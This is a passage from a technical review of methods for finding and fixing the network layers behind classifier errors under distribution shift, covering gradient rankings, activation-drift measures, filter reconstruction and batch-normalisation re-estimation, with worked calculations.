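The overall average follows from the other two: (15 × 6.2 − 20 × 1.4) / 35 ≈ 1.9. The diagnosed choice ranked 11th, fixing about five more errors than the average choice and eleven fewer than the best. A random choice would rank 11th or better with probability 11/35, or about 0.31. Pasichnyk concludes that the diagnosis was no better than random selection.

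This test could hardly have given a positive result, though, because only first place would have passed the usual 5% threshold. The probability of placing second or better by chance is 2/35, or 0.057. The diagnosis could still be moderately useful, even though it placed 11th on one network.

The diagnosis's limited usefulness seems to come from conv4_x, the group with the largest norm. Apart from the diagnosed choice, the 14 choices that included conv4_x fixed an average of 6.1 errors. An engineer who retrained conv4_x and two random groups could have expected to do almost as well as by following the full diagnosis. Pasichnyk points out that the diagnosis scores each group separately and doesn't measure how groups work in combination. The experiment can't show whether retraining conv4_x alone would have been enough, because every run retrained exactly three groups.

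### How the earlier version reached the opposite conclusion

In the second version of the paper, Pasichnyk claimed that gradients on misclassified images do identify the layers to retrain. That version compared this diagnosis with three alternatives based on "friction", a damping term that a different optimiser adjusts for each weight during training.

| What was retrained | Errors fixed | New errors | Net |
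|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups with the largest gradients | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| Three groups with the most friction | 62 | 40 | +22 |
| The 30% of weights with the most friction | 42 | 59 | −17 |
| The 15% of weights with the most friction | 46 | 56 | −10 |

The diagnosis looks successful compared with the methods in the last two rows, but unlike the diagnosis, those methods rank by friction and select scattered weights instead of whole groups. The comparison therefore can't establish whether another set of three groups would have done as well.

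The earlier version also emphasised that the repair needed about 82% less computing than training the whole network for 200 passes. Retraining other choices of three groups for the same 30 passes would save a similar amount, so the saving does not test the diagnosis. Comparing accuracy with full retraining would not have tested it either. Freezing part of a network can help simply by limiting forgetting, so several choices may beat full retraining, as two did when Lee and colleagues damaged the last layer. To test a diagnosis, an experimenter has to compare the groups it identifies with the other possible choices.

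Comparing against only a few random picks is a weak version of that test, and Pasichnyk blames this kind of baseline for the earlier mistake. For example, the choice ranked 11th beats 24 of the other 34, so it has a 71% chance of beating one random pick, a 34% chance of beating all of three, and a 15% chance of beating all of five.

In the second row of the table, the three groups with the most friction were the first batch normalisation, conv4_x and conv3_x. This combination must be one of the 35 choices in the later test, but its net result of +22 is higher than the best result in that test. Either the procedure changed, or repeating the same repair can shift the result by at least four errors. A shift of four errors is most of the gap between the diagnosed choice and the average.

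### Gradients as a guide to which layers not to retrain

Pasichnyk finds the bottom of the ranking more useful than the top. The most harmful choices included low-ranked groups, and the worst of them added 20 errors. Pasichnyk therefore recommends using gradients on errors to avoid harm rather than to find what needs repair. This would be useful in practice because someone correcting a deployed classifier usually wants above all to keep what already works.

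A plausible reason is that small changes to a group do little to correct the misclassified images if its gradient on those images is very small. Retraining still changes the group's weights, however, which can cause errors on images that the network already classifies correctly.

One of the paper's other findings fits this badly. The first batch normalisation ranks sixth of seven, but it belongs to all three of the best choices. Following the advice to avoid the two lowest-ranked groups would have left ten choices, none of them among the top three. The warning may apply only to the final layer, whose gradient norm is less than a fifth of the next lowest, and not to low gradients in general. The success of batch normalisation may also be due to chance. If all 35 results were in random order, some group would appear in all three of the best choices about 45% of the time.

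*Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* gives the warning some independent support. When its experiments chose the channels to retrain at random, leaving out the lowest-ranked layers improved accuracy at first. Unlike Pasichnyk's ranking, this one also accounts for memory use, but the result also suggests that the bottom of a gradient ranking can be informative even when the exact order at the top is not.

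### Differences of a few images

The difference between the best choice and no repair is 18 images out of 10,000, or 0.18 percentage points. Accuracy on a fixed test set can vary by this much for reasons unrelated to the choice of layers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that repeated trainings on CIFAR-10 differ noticeably in accuracy on the test set but hardly at all on the distribution the test images are drawn from. A network that does better on these 10,000 images may therefore do no better on another 10,000.

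A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain most of the spread among the 35 results. The first repair changed 104 images from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the net result would have a standard deviation of √104, or about 10 images. Among 35 results with that standard deviation and an average of 1.9, the lowest would typically be around −20 and the highest around +23. The actual extremes were −20 and +18. The calculation is approximate because all 35 runs started from the same network and used the same test images, and other choices may have changed more or fewer images than the first repair did.

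The evidence for an advantage from including conv4_x is somewhat stronger. The gap between +6.2 and −1.4 is a little over twice its standard error, by the same calculation.

The training log of the first repair shows similar fluctuations within a single run. Compared with the starting network, the network made 4 fewer test errors after the first pass, 16 more after the tenth, the same number after the twentieth and 6 fewer at the end. Some of this is normal, since the learning rate was much higher in the middle of the run than at the end. Still, the number of errors varied within this one run by more than half the difference between the best and worst of the 35 choices.

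Pasichnyk also used the same test images to make the diagnosis and to score the repairs. If this had any effect on the diagnosis, it probably favoured it, so it does not explain the poor rank. It is likely to have inflated the best choice's +18, which is the highest of 35 noisy results. An engineer using exhaustive search as a repair method would need one set of labelled images to find the best choice and another to measure how good it is. Lee and colleagues did this when they chose the best block for each shift.

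### Whether the result should carry over to shifted images

CIFAR-10's test images come from the same distribution as its training images, so Pasichnyk's network had no shift to correct. The errors remaining after successful training were on difficult images, and they may have had no common cause in any group of layers for a diagnosis to find.

The choice of layers also matters less when a network is already right 95% of the time. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer while updating only some of its layers at a time. On CIFAR-10, choosing those layers at random gave 97.93% accuracy, 0.19 points below a method that learned which layers to choose. On CIFAR-100, random choice gave 86.19%, 1.64 points below the learned choice.

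Under a distribution shift, the differences can be far larger. Lee and colleagues tested gradual unfreezing, which starts by training one end of the network and adds the other layers step by step. The order alone made a clear difference:

| Dataset | Starting from the first layers | Starting from the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 69.9% | 77.8% |
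| CelebA (misleading clue) | 71.9% | 78.5% |

Differences of two to eight points are much easier to distinguish from chance than a difference of 0.18 points, so Pasichnyk's negative result is not good evidence that gradients are useless for choosing layers after a shift. Relative gradient norm correctly identified the blocks that Lee and colleagues had damaged, but it missed much of the available gain on their shifted datasets.

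Pasichnyk's objection to weak baselines carries over more directly than the ranking does. A rule that beats full fine-tuning on sketches or street photographs might still make only an average choice among those available. But testing every choice takes much more computation in larger networks. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) trained classifiers on all 220 sets of three layers from BERT-base, a 12-layer language model whose weights stayed frozen. This took several hours of graphics-card time, and a 24-layer model has 2,024 such sets.

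With seven groups and a small target set, testing all 35 choices takes a modest amount of compute. Pasichnyk's 35 runs of 30 passes add up to 1,050 passes, about as many as five full trainings. Lee and colleagues used only 1,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10-C, a fiftieth of CIFAR-10's training set, so the same 35 runs on those images would process as much data as 21 passes over the full training set. Repeating the test on ten separately trained networks would therefore be practical. A single rank of 11th is weak evidence, but a diagnosis with no information would average 11th or better across ten networks only about 1% to 2% of the time.

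## Comparing how each layer responds to source and target images

Measuring activation drift doesn't require the labels or repeated training runs that retraining experiments like Pasichnyk's need. A researcher runs source and target images through the same frozen network and compares each layer's outputs for the two sets. The simplest comparison uses each channel's mean and variance, which batch normalisation already stores for the source images. But outputs with the same mean and variance can still differ, so some researchers train a second classifier to distinguish source outputs from target outputs.

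### Turning an error rate into a score

The H-divergence measures how well such a classifier can do:

d(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|.

Here h is a classifier that returns 1 for "source" and 0 for "target", and P_S and P_T are the shares of source and target outputs for which it returns 1. The maximum is over a chosen set H of classifiers, such as all linear ones.

Suppose there are 100 source and 100 target images, and the best classifier answers "source" for 90 of the source images and 20 of the target images. The score is 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4. The classifier made 10 + 20 = 30 mistakes on 200 images, an error rate e of 0.15. For sets of equal size, the formula simplifies to

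d = 2 · (1 − 2e),

which also gives 1.4. Guessing (e = 0.5) gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. Aljundi and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Lightweight Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Convolutional Filter Reconstruction*, write that a bigger error means a bigger divergence, but by their own formula it means a smaller one.

Other measures of drift can disagree with this one. *Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (2026) compared features from three domains. A classifier could tell any two of them apart with at least 97.3% accuracy, but the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance, two common measures of the distance between distributions, were small. A classifier can separate domains using a small, consistent difference, whereas these distances also depend on how large the difference is. The pair that was easiest to tell apart was also not the pair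 with the largest distances.

In *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), eight drift scores computed without training a domain classifier failed to separate two collections of skin-lesion images. They averaged about 0.41, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Classifiers trained on the same features reached 0.72 to 0.81. A low drift score may therefore mean only that the measure failed to detect a difference.

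### Product photographs, webcam pictures and grey copies

Aljundi and Tuytelaars applied the H-divergence to AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained version on Amazon, a set of product photographs, mostly with white backgrounds, from the Office collection. They compared these images with two target sets: Webcam, which shows similar objects in real rooms, and Amazon-Gray, which contains the Amazon photographs converted to grey.

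They scored each filter separately. A first-layer filter outputs a 55 by 55 grid, so each image became a list of 3,025 numbers. A linear classifier used this list to predict which set the image came from. They repeated this for every filter in every convolutional layer.

The scores appear as histograms, without averages for each layer. Filters in the first layers tended to have higher scores than those in later layers, and Aljundi and Tuytelaars conclude that the first layers are even more susceptible to domain shift. Some first-layer filters gave almost the same outputs for both sets, while others gave clearly different ones. No later filter's outputs matched as closely as those of the best first-layer filters, which they attribute to every later filter receiving input from some affected filters.

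The comparison between layers isn't quite fair, however, because the classifier for a first-layer filter in AlexNet has 3,025 inputs, while the classifier for a third-layer filter has only 13 × 13 = 169. Amazon and Webcam together contain about 3,600 images. With 3,025 inputs, a linear classifier can usually separate that many images without error even if they are assigned to the two sets at random, but with 169 inputs it can't. Aljundi and Tuytelaars don't mention testing their classifiers on held-out images. The extra inputs would raise the first-layer scores, but they can't explain everything, because some first-layer filters still scored low.

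There is also a mathematical reason to expect more drift near the input. If r is the complete output of one layer and g(r) is the output of the next, any classifier h that works on g(r) can also be applied to r by computing h(g(r)). So if H contains every possible classifier, the divergence of a whole layer cannot exceed that of the layer before it, and it is largest in the pixels. Scores for single filters or linear classifiers can rise with depth, because a layer can combine several channels or make an existing difference easier to detect. But a high score in conv1 would be normal even in a network that handles the shift perfectly.

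### General features can still drift

Researchers retrained only the last layers because they believed that edges and colours occur in every dataset, whereas the features in late layers are specific to the training task. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) still uses this argument to explain why gradients from the last layer work best for predicting accuracy.

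Aljundi and Tuytelaars agree that early features are general but argue that domain shift can still affect them. An edge detector is as useful in a cluttered room as on a white background, but it responds in many more places in the room. Later layers were trained on the responses to white backgrounds, so the extra edges may cause errors.

Later work supports this only in part. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020) reached the conclusion in its title for medical images. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) measured how well each layer of an ImageNet network transferred to other datasets. The first two layers transferred poorly, but from the third layer onwards, transferability declined with depth on nine datasets, in line with the older belief. *DomainDrop* (2023) trained a domain classifier at every layer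 and found domain-specific features in both early and late ones. The *LeanTTA* results showed that deeper layers can also drift more than early ones. The layer that drifts most therefore seems to depend on the shift and the measure, and no general rule holds for all networks.

### Rebuilding affected filters from unaffected ones

Aljundi and Tuytelaars used drift to repair the network without retraining it. Their method replaces the output of a badly affected filter with a prediction from less affected filters in the same layer.

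It first measures each filter's drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is quicker to compute than the H-divergence:

Δ = Σ P_T(i) · log(P_T(i) / P_S(i)),

where P_S(i) and P_T(i) are the shares of the filter's source and target outputs that fall into range i. Every grid position counts as a separate value, so one image supplies 3,025 of them.

The method then looks for a way to predict each filter's output y from the outputs xⱼ of all filters at the same position, including the filter itself. Using source images only, it minimises

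Σ (y − β₀ − Σ xⱼβⱼ)² + λ · Σ Δⱼ|βⱼ|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes weight placed on filters that drift, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A filter's output can always be predicted perfectly by giving the filter itself a weight of 1, which adds a penalty of λ times its drift. If that penalty is high and other filters predict the output well, the filter's own weight falls to zero and the method marks it for replacement. An ordinary linear regression then fits the final weights for the filters that replace it.

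A filter that responds to the contrast between red and green barely responds to a grey photograph. In the colour photographs, its output often coincided with certain brightness edges, which remain after conversion to grey. The method uses those edges to estimate what the colour filter would have output.

The results below include DSLR, a third part of Office, taken with a better camera than Webcam.

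| Target images | Unchanged | First layer rebuilt | Second layer rebuilt | Third layer rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 60.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| DSLR | 65.8% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Amazon-Gray | 94.8% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |

Rebuilding the first layer also raised accuracy from 75.0% to 80.0% on traffic signs photographed in the dark, from 54.6% to 56.7% on MNIST-M, and from 85.2% to 86.7% when a network trained on photographs of animals classified paintings. The procedure took about five minutes on a desktop processor. On Amazon-Gray, a single target image brought some improvement, and using more than ten brought no further gain.

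The gains on Webcam and DSLR are small, about 12 more correct answers on Webcam's 795 images and about 7 on DSLR's 498. The grey result is based on about 60 images, which makes it more reliable. It fits Aljundi and Tuytelaars's explanation that the problem is missing colour, which the first layer detects, and that by the third layer it is too late to correct. But the method works only if other filters can predict the affected one. If filters in deeper layers overlap less in what they detect, rebuilding them would help less regardless of where the problem began. On Webcam, where the first layers drifted most, rebuilding the first layer still left 38% of the answers wrong.

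### Drift that the classifier ignores

Amazon-Gray also shows how harmless drift can be. Some first-layer filters had very different outputs for the colour and grey versions, yet the unchanged network classified 94.8% of the grey images correctly. (It had an advantage, since it had already seen the same photographs in colour during fine-tuning.)

A drift measure based only on activations does not distinguish changes that affect the class scores from changes that don't. The final linear layer computes the scores Wr from the activations r, so a shift that changes the activations by Δr changes the scores by WΔr. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, W combines 512 channels into ten scores, so the activations can move any distance in at least 502 independent directions without changing a score.

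In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) adds a numerical code for each image's domain to the activations and gives it a weight of zero in the final layer. Every prediction stays the same, but the accuracy of a classifier that identifies the domain from the activations rises from 94.9% to 100% on PACS and from 66.7% to 100% on Office-Home. The result follows from the construction, so it proves that drift and error can be unrelated but doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

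Measuring drift only where it affects the classifier's prediction should work better. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) traces the loss of accuracy under shift to activations that move away from the final layer's weights for the correct class. *Detecting Domain Shift in Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (2024) studied classifiers that cut a tissue image into patches and give some more weight than others. Measuring drift on patches chosen by those weights worked better than measuring it on randomly chosen patches, which gave the worst results.

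Opposing changes can also partly cancel before they reach the class scores, but the network can still misclassify the image. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026), channels with positive and negative weights cancelled each other's responses more strongly on corrupted images than on clean ones. Accuracy still fell from 87.6% to 34.7% under the heaviest noise.

### Separating a layer's own drift from inherited drift

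Because a layer can inherit drift, a researcher has to compare each layer's drift with that of the layer before it. This is easiest with pairs of images, such as a photograph x and its grey copy x′. The relative drift of layer l is then

Dₗ = ‖rₗ(x′) − rₗ(x)‖ / ‖rₗ(x)‖,

and the ratio Dₗ / Dₗ₋₁ shows whether the layer enlarges or reduces the difference it receives. Here are two invented networks:

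| | conv1 | conv2_x | conv3_x | conv4_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in network A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ratio to previous block | – | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Drift in network B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ratio to previous block | – | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

In both networks, the output of conv4_x differs a lot between source and target images, but nearly all of this difference comes from earlier layers. In network A, the difference is already large after conv1. In network B, it is small until conv3_x makes it eight times larger, so conv3_x is a better place to look for the cause of the errors. Choosing the first layer whose output differs would usually point to conv1 instead, because its output nearly always changes a little under a natural shift.

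A high ratio doesn't prove that a layer causes the errors. Conv3_x may enlarge every small disturbance, including harmless ones. To check, a researcher can disturb its input by a similar amount on source images and see whether the ratio is just as high. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports a related comparison for vision transformers. The method merges some image patches inside the network to save computation, which slightly disturbs the activations. The measured amplification of disturbances from early layers was 0.60 on clean images and 0.74 to 0.92 on corrupted ones. So the size of the drift in a late layer depends on both the original disturbance and how strongly the layers in between react to it.

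*RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) also compares consecutive layers, and its method doesn't need paired images. Between layer l and the next, the activations of an image x move from one point to another. The method compares the length of this direct step with that of a detour through the position of a second image, x′, at layer l. If the direct step has length 3, the distance from x to x′ at layer l is 4 and the distance from x′ to the end of the step is 5, the relative detour is (4 + 5 − 3) / 3 = 2. The method computes this value and an angle for 12 consecutive steps, then measures how much the results differ between same-domain and different-domain pairs.

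Cadet and colleagues use the final score to predict which additional training data will help on a target domain, and it was the best of the compared measures in six of ten settings. It is less suited to locating errors because it combines all 12 steps. The detour formula also leaves out where x′ itself goes in the next layer, so it can't show whether a layer treats the two images differently or just receives images that are already far apart.

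### Does more drift mean lower accuracy?

*A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) compares a network's responses to source and target tissue images. It averages each filter's output over each image, measures how far the distribution of these averages differs between source and target, and takes the mean difference over all filters in the last convolutional layer. Stacke and colleagues extended this measure to every layer in 2020. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), they found that larger differences were associated with much lower performance, but the strength of this link depended on the layer, network, dataset and choice of distance. An engineer would therefore need labelled results from earlier shifts to know which layer to watch.

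*XTransfer* (2025) measured drift and accuracy at each layer of networks that its method transfers between different kinds of sensor data using few examples. Accuracy rose with depth while drift stayed low, and began to fall where drift became large. Larger drift also correlated with larger losses of accuracy. These results come closer to identifying the responsible layer, but a correlation can't show whether reducing drift in that layer would restore accuracy.

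Drift also takes different forms. *HOLE* (2025) examined how CIFAR-10-C images group in the eleventh layer of a vision transformer. Clean images formed 33 groups, and images with the strongest noise formed 128. The groups rarely mixed classes, but each class had split into many small groups. Noise did the most damage and fog the least, matching the ranking by accuracy. *NEO* (2025) found that much of the drift was a shift common to all images. Moving the average of the corrupted activations back to the clean average made the two sets much more similar, and also correcting each class separately added little. A common shift is easier to correct than split classes, but a single drift score could be equally high for both.

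### Which parts of an image give the domain away

Tommasi, Lanzi and colleagues (2016), in *Learning the Roots of Visual Domain Shift*, studied which parts of an image differ between domains. They fine-tuned a close relative of AlexNet to distinguish two domains of the Office dataset. They then covered one 16 by 16 pixel square of an image at a time, moving the square in steps of 8 pixels, to make about 1,000 partly covered copies. For each copy, they measured how much the 4,096 outputs of a late layer differed from those for the complete image. A large difference means that the covered area has high "domainness", and the values together form a map of domainness across the image.

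Tommasi and colleagues used manual outlines of the objects to compare average domainness on the objects and in the background. For Amazon and DSLR, it was 0.48 on the objects and 0.43 in the background. For DSLR and Webcam, it was 0.44 and 0.41. For Amazon and Webcam, they report 0.27 and 0.24, yet say that the background is mainly responsible. That would make sense given Amazon's white backgrounds, but either the conclusion is wrong or the two numbers are swapped.

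They also classified the objects from small patches, which they sorted into three groups by domainness. When source and target patches came from the same group, average accuracy was 54.7% for low, 59.4% for medium and 53.8% for high domainness. Patches with low domainness look most alike in both domains, but some of them, such as a patch of plain wall, may not help to identify the object. Combining nine patch-based classifiers with one for the whole image gave 75.3%, compared with 68.6% for the whole image alone, though combining ten classifiers may help whether or not domainness guides the choice of patches.

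These maps come from a network that learned to recognise domains. They show what distinguishes two sets of images, but an object classifier may ignore those differences.

### Influence scores for altered texture, style and background

Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter (2023), in *Interpreting the decisions of CNNs via influence functions*, started from the object classifier itself, an older 16-layer network called VGG16. They used 50 test pictures from ten groups of ImageNet classes, along with three altered versions of each: on a white background, in the style of a famous painting, and with the texture of another object, such as elephant skin on a cat.

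An influence score estimates how the loss on a test picture z would change if a training picture x counted slightly more during training:

I(x, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇L(x),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and M is the matrix of its second derivatives over the training data. Aamir and colleagues computed separate scores for each layer's weights, using about 30,000 training pictures.

The white-background versions had layer scores much like those of the originals, and the network classified nearly all of them correctly, so this is another large pixel change that did little harm. For pictures in a painted style, the scores varied most in the middle layers, and the network classified some of them correctly. For pictures with a texture taken from another object, the scores peaked in the last layers, and the network misclassified all of them, usually as that other object.

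Aamir and colleagues suggest retraining the layers that stand out, but they did not test this. They illustrate the layer pattern with three classes, each with only five pictures per version. The peaks are hard to compare because the average scores for painted pictures range from 0.00003 for cats to about a billion for buses, so a few extreme values could determine where a peak appears. They also associate higher scores with correct answers, although by the printed formula a positive score means that giving the training picture more weight would increase the loss.

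## Blood-cell images from a second dataset: the role of batch normalisation

Batch normalisation layers keep using their stored statistics even when activations drift. *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift* (Tsutsui, Su and Wen, 2023) concluded that these layers had nearly ruined a blood-cell classifier.

The networks sorted white blood cells into five types: neutrophils, eosinophils, basophils, monocytes and lymphocytes. They were trained on 10,175 microscope images from the Raabin-WBC dataset. Tsutsui and colleagues tested them on 4,339 other Raabin-WBC images from the same microscope and on the 257 images of LISC, an older dataset made with different staining and imaging equipment.

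ResNet-50 and VGG16 both started from ImageNet weights and classified more than 98% of the Raabin-WBC test images correctly. On LISC, VGG16's accuracy fell to 74.44% and ResNet-50's to 23.11%. Random guessing would give 20%, and labelling every image "lymphocyte" would give 23.0%.

### The search for the cause

ResNets usually outperform VGG networks, so Tsutsui and colleagues considered two differences in architecture that might explain the gap. VGG16 ends in several fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, while ResNet-50 has only one. ResNet-50 also has batch normalisation, which the original VGG16 lacks. They left a third difference, the shortcut connections, unchanged because these define a ResNet.

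| Network | Change | Accuracy on LISC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 23.11 ± 3.04% |
| ResNet-50 | extra fully connected layers | 27.74 ± 3.44% |
| VGG16 | none | 74.44 ± 2.72% |
| VGG16 | with batch normalisation | 33.74 ± 8.04% |
| ResNet-50 | group normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 73.07 ± 2.07% |
| ResNet-50 | batch normalisation frozen at ImageNet values | 51.48 ± 7.14% |
| ResNet-50 | same, with only the last 16 layers trained | 74.28 ± 2.48% |

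(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over repeated training runs.)

The extra fully connected layers raised the score by less than five points, whereas adding batch normalisation to VGG16 lowered its score by about 41. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore identified batch normalisation as the cause and tried three remedies. One of them, group normalisation, computes a mean and variance from groups of channels within each image, so it doesn't rely on stored statistics that may not match a new dataset. With group normalisation, ResNet-50 scored close to VGG16.

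Another remedy was to keep the batch normalisation layers at their ImageNet values while the rest of the network learned from Raabin-WBC. This more than doubled accuracy on LISC, to 51.48%. Freezing the early layers as well closed the rest of the gap. Tsutsui and colleagues call this last remedy "more of a hack" because they can't explain why the version with group normalisation needed no frozen layers.

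### What exchanging parts can establish

This kind of experiment, called an ablation, shows whether a component makes a difference in the networks tested. The evidence here is fairly strong, because adding batch normalisation hurt one architecture and replacing it helped another. The differences of 40 to 50 points are also far too large to be explained by the small test set, which gives a standard error of about three points.

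The ablation can't show how batch normalisation causes errors on LISC. Each version of a network started from ImageNet weights trained with its own kind of normalisation and was then trained on Raabin-WBC, so the convolutions differ too. The stored statistics may be wrong for LISC, or training with batch normalisation may have produced features that don't work on LISC.

The ResNet-50 result does not show that batch normalisation always has this effect. In *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) ran the same test from Raabin-WBC to LISC with newer networks. EfficientNetV2-M, which also uses batch normalisation, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 74.38%. A vision transformer without batch normalisation reached 62.28%, though its runs varied widely. The best result, 85.85%, came from a classifier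 built on an image generator. ResNet-50's collapse must therefore also depend on something else, perhaps the training procedure. For example, Tsutsui and colleagues avoided colour changes in their training images, and colour is one of the main differences between the two datasets.

Replacing batch normalisation also left many errors. The published class accuracies for one ResNet-50 with group normalisation imply that it misclassified 66 LISC images, 38 of which showed basophils. Only 212 training images showed basophils, so some of the remaining errors may come from too few examples.

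### A channel with the wrong mean and variance

The effect of outdated statistics is easy to calculate for one channel. Suppose it had mean 0 and variance 1 on the source images, and these are the values the layer stored. On the target images, a different stain gives it mean 2 and variance 4. With γ = 1 and β = 0, and ignoring the tiny constant ε, the layer computes

y = (x − 0) / 1 = x with the stored statistics, and
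y = (x − 2) / 2 with statistics re-estimated on the target images.

| Value on a target image | Output, stored | After ReLU | Output, re-estimated | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With the stored statistics, the output still has mean 2 and variance 4. If the values follow a normal distribution, ReLU passed on half of them during training, and its average output, counting zeros, was 0.40. It now passes on 84% of them, and the average is 2.17. The next convolution, which was trained on the smaller values, receives inputs more than five times as large on average.

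Re-estimation restores the channel's mean to 0 and its variance to 1. If the stain turned each value x into 2x + 2, re-estimation also restores every individual value. For example, the stain changes a source value of 1 to 4, and re-estimation changes it back to 1. But the mean could also have risen because the target images contain more of the cells that this channel detects. In that case, the higher mean is correct information, and re-estimation removes it.

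The effect of a shift also depends on the stored variance. If activations move by 0.5, a layer with a stored standard deviation of 1 passes on a shift of 0.5, while one with a stored standard deviation of 0.1 passes on a shift of 5. This might explain why ImageNet statistics worked much better on LISC than Raabin-WBC statistics did, even though they describe neither blood-cell dataset. Blood-cell pictures from one collection look much alike, so some channels may vary little on them and have small stored variances, whereas ImageNet's photographs are far more varied. Comparing the stored variances of the two networks would be a simple way to check this guess.

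### Re-estimating the statistics on target images

*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) proposed replacing the stored statistics with ones from the target images. This requires only passing target images through the network, without labels or gradient steps. In 2020, two groups tested the idea on corrupted images.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used networks already trained on ImageNet and estimated new statistics separately for each type and severity of corruption in ImageNet-C. For small batches, they mixed the old and new values:

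μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ,

and likewise for the variance. Here μₛ is the stored mean, μₜ is the mean of n target images, and N sets how many images the stored mean counts for. With N = 16 and n = 8, the channel above would get a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 2, so the mixture corrects only part of the shift.

ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.6% when the batch-normalisation statistics came from batches of eight images, and to 50.7% when they came from all 50,000 images of each corruption. Results improved across 25 networks. Even a single image helped if its statistics were mixed with the stored ones.

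In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recalculated the statistics for every batch without mixing in the old ones. Batches of about 100 images gave most of the benefit. Reusing the statistics from the first batch of each corruption for all later batches worked almost as well. The benefit therefore comes from using statistics that suit the shift, even if they were calculated from other images.

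In another experiment, on CIFAR-10-C, they re-estimated only the last batch normalisation layer of a ResNet-20. The results were worse than with no re-estimation. Correcting the last layer couldn't make up for the mismatch that had built up in the earlier layers.

The method remains useful on corrupted images. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) applied it to one network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.17 percentage points. The average gain was 25.94 points for noise but only 4.55 for weather effects such as fog and snow.

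Some evidence also comes from microscopy. *RxRx1* (2023) describes 125,510 fluorescence images of human cells from 51 rounds of experiments, each with its own technical variations. Of the two correction methods it compares, only re-estimated batch normalisation generalised to new rounds. *FUSION* (2022) mixes source and target statistics to correct for staining differences between medical centres. Tsutsui and colleagues do not report such a test on LISC, although it would need only the 257 images, not their labels.

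### When re-estimation fails

Small batches give unreliable estimates. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports these accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, where the network scored 71.7% with its stored statistics:

| Images per batch | Accuracy with re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5% |
| 8 | 76.7% |
| 16 | 81.1% |
| 32 | 83.4% |
| 64 | 84.5% |
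| 200 | 85.2% |

Small batches probably harm late layers more than early ones, because late layers have smaller grids. In a ResNet-18 with standard input, four images give 50,176 values per channel after conv1 but only 196 after conv5_x. A batch of four images also can't include all ten classes.

That second difficulty persists in large batches if the target set has different class proportions. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give a simple example. A channel averages −2 for one class and 2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the classifier uses only the sign. With equal classes, the overall mean is 0 and the error rate is 2.3%. If seven eighths of the target images belong to the first class, the mean falls to −1.5, and moving it back to 0 shifts the first class from −2 to −0.5. Almost a third of that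 class is then misclassified, and the overall error rate rises to about 27%. Without the adjustment, the error rate would have stayed at 2.3%.

The same effect appeared on CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy after re-estimation fell below 50% when the target images came from a single class. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 batch normalisation layers unchanged kept accuracy high, but leaving the first layers unchanged didn't help. Channels in late layers are more class-specific, so a change in their mean may reflect only a change in the mix of classes.

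Large batches can even make this problem worse. When *TTN* (2023) sorted the test images by class, so that most batches contained only one class, larger batches gave higher error rates. Its own method mixes source and target statistics in proportions that vary by layer.

The blood-cell datasets have very different class proportions. Neutrophils make up 61% of the Raabin-WBC training images but 22% of LISC, while basophils make up 2% and 21%. Re-estimating every layer's statistics on LISC could therefore do harm even if the stored statistics are badly wrong.

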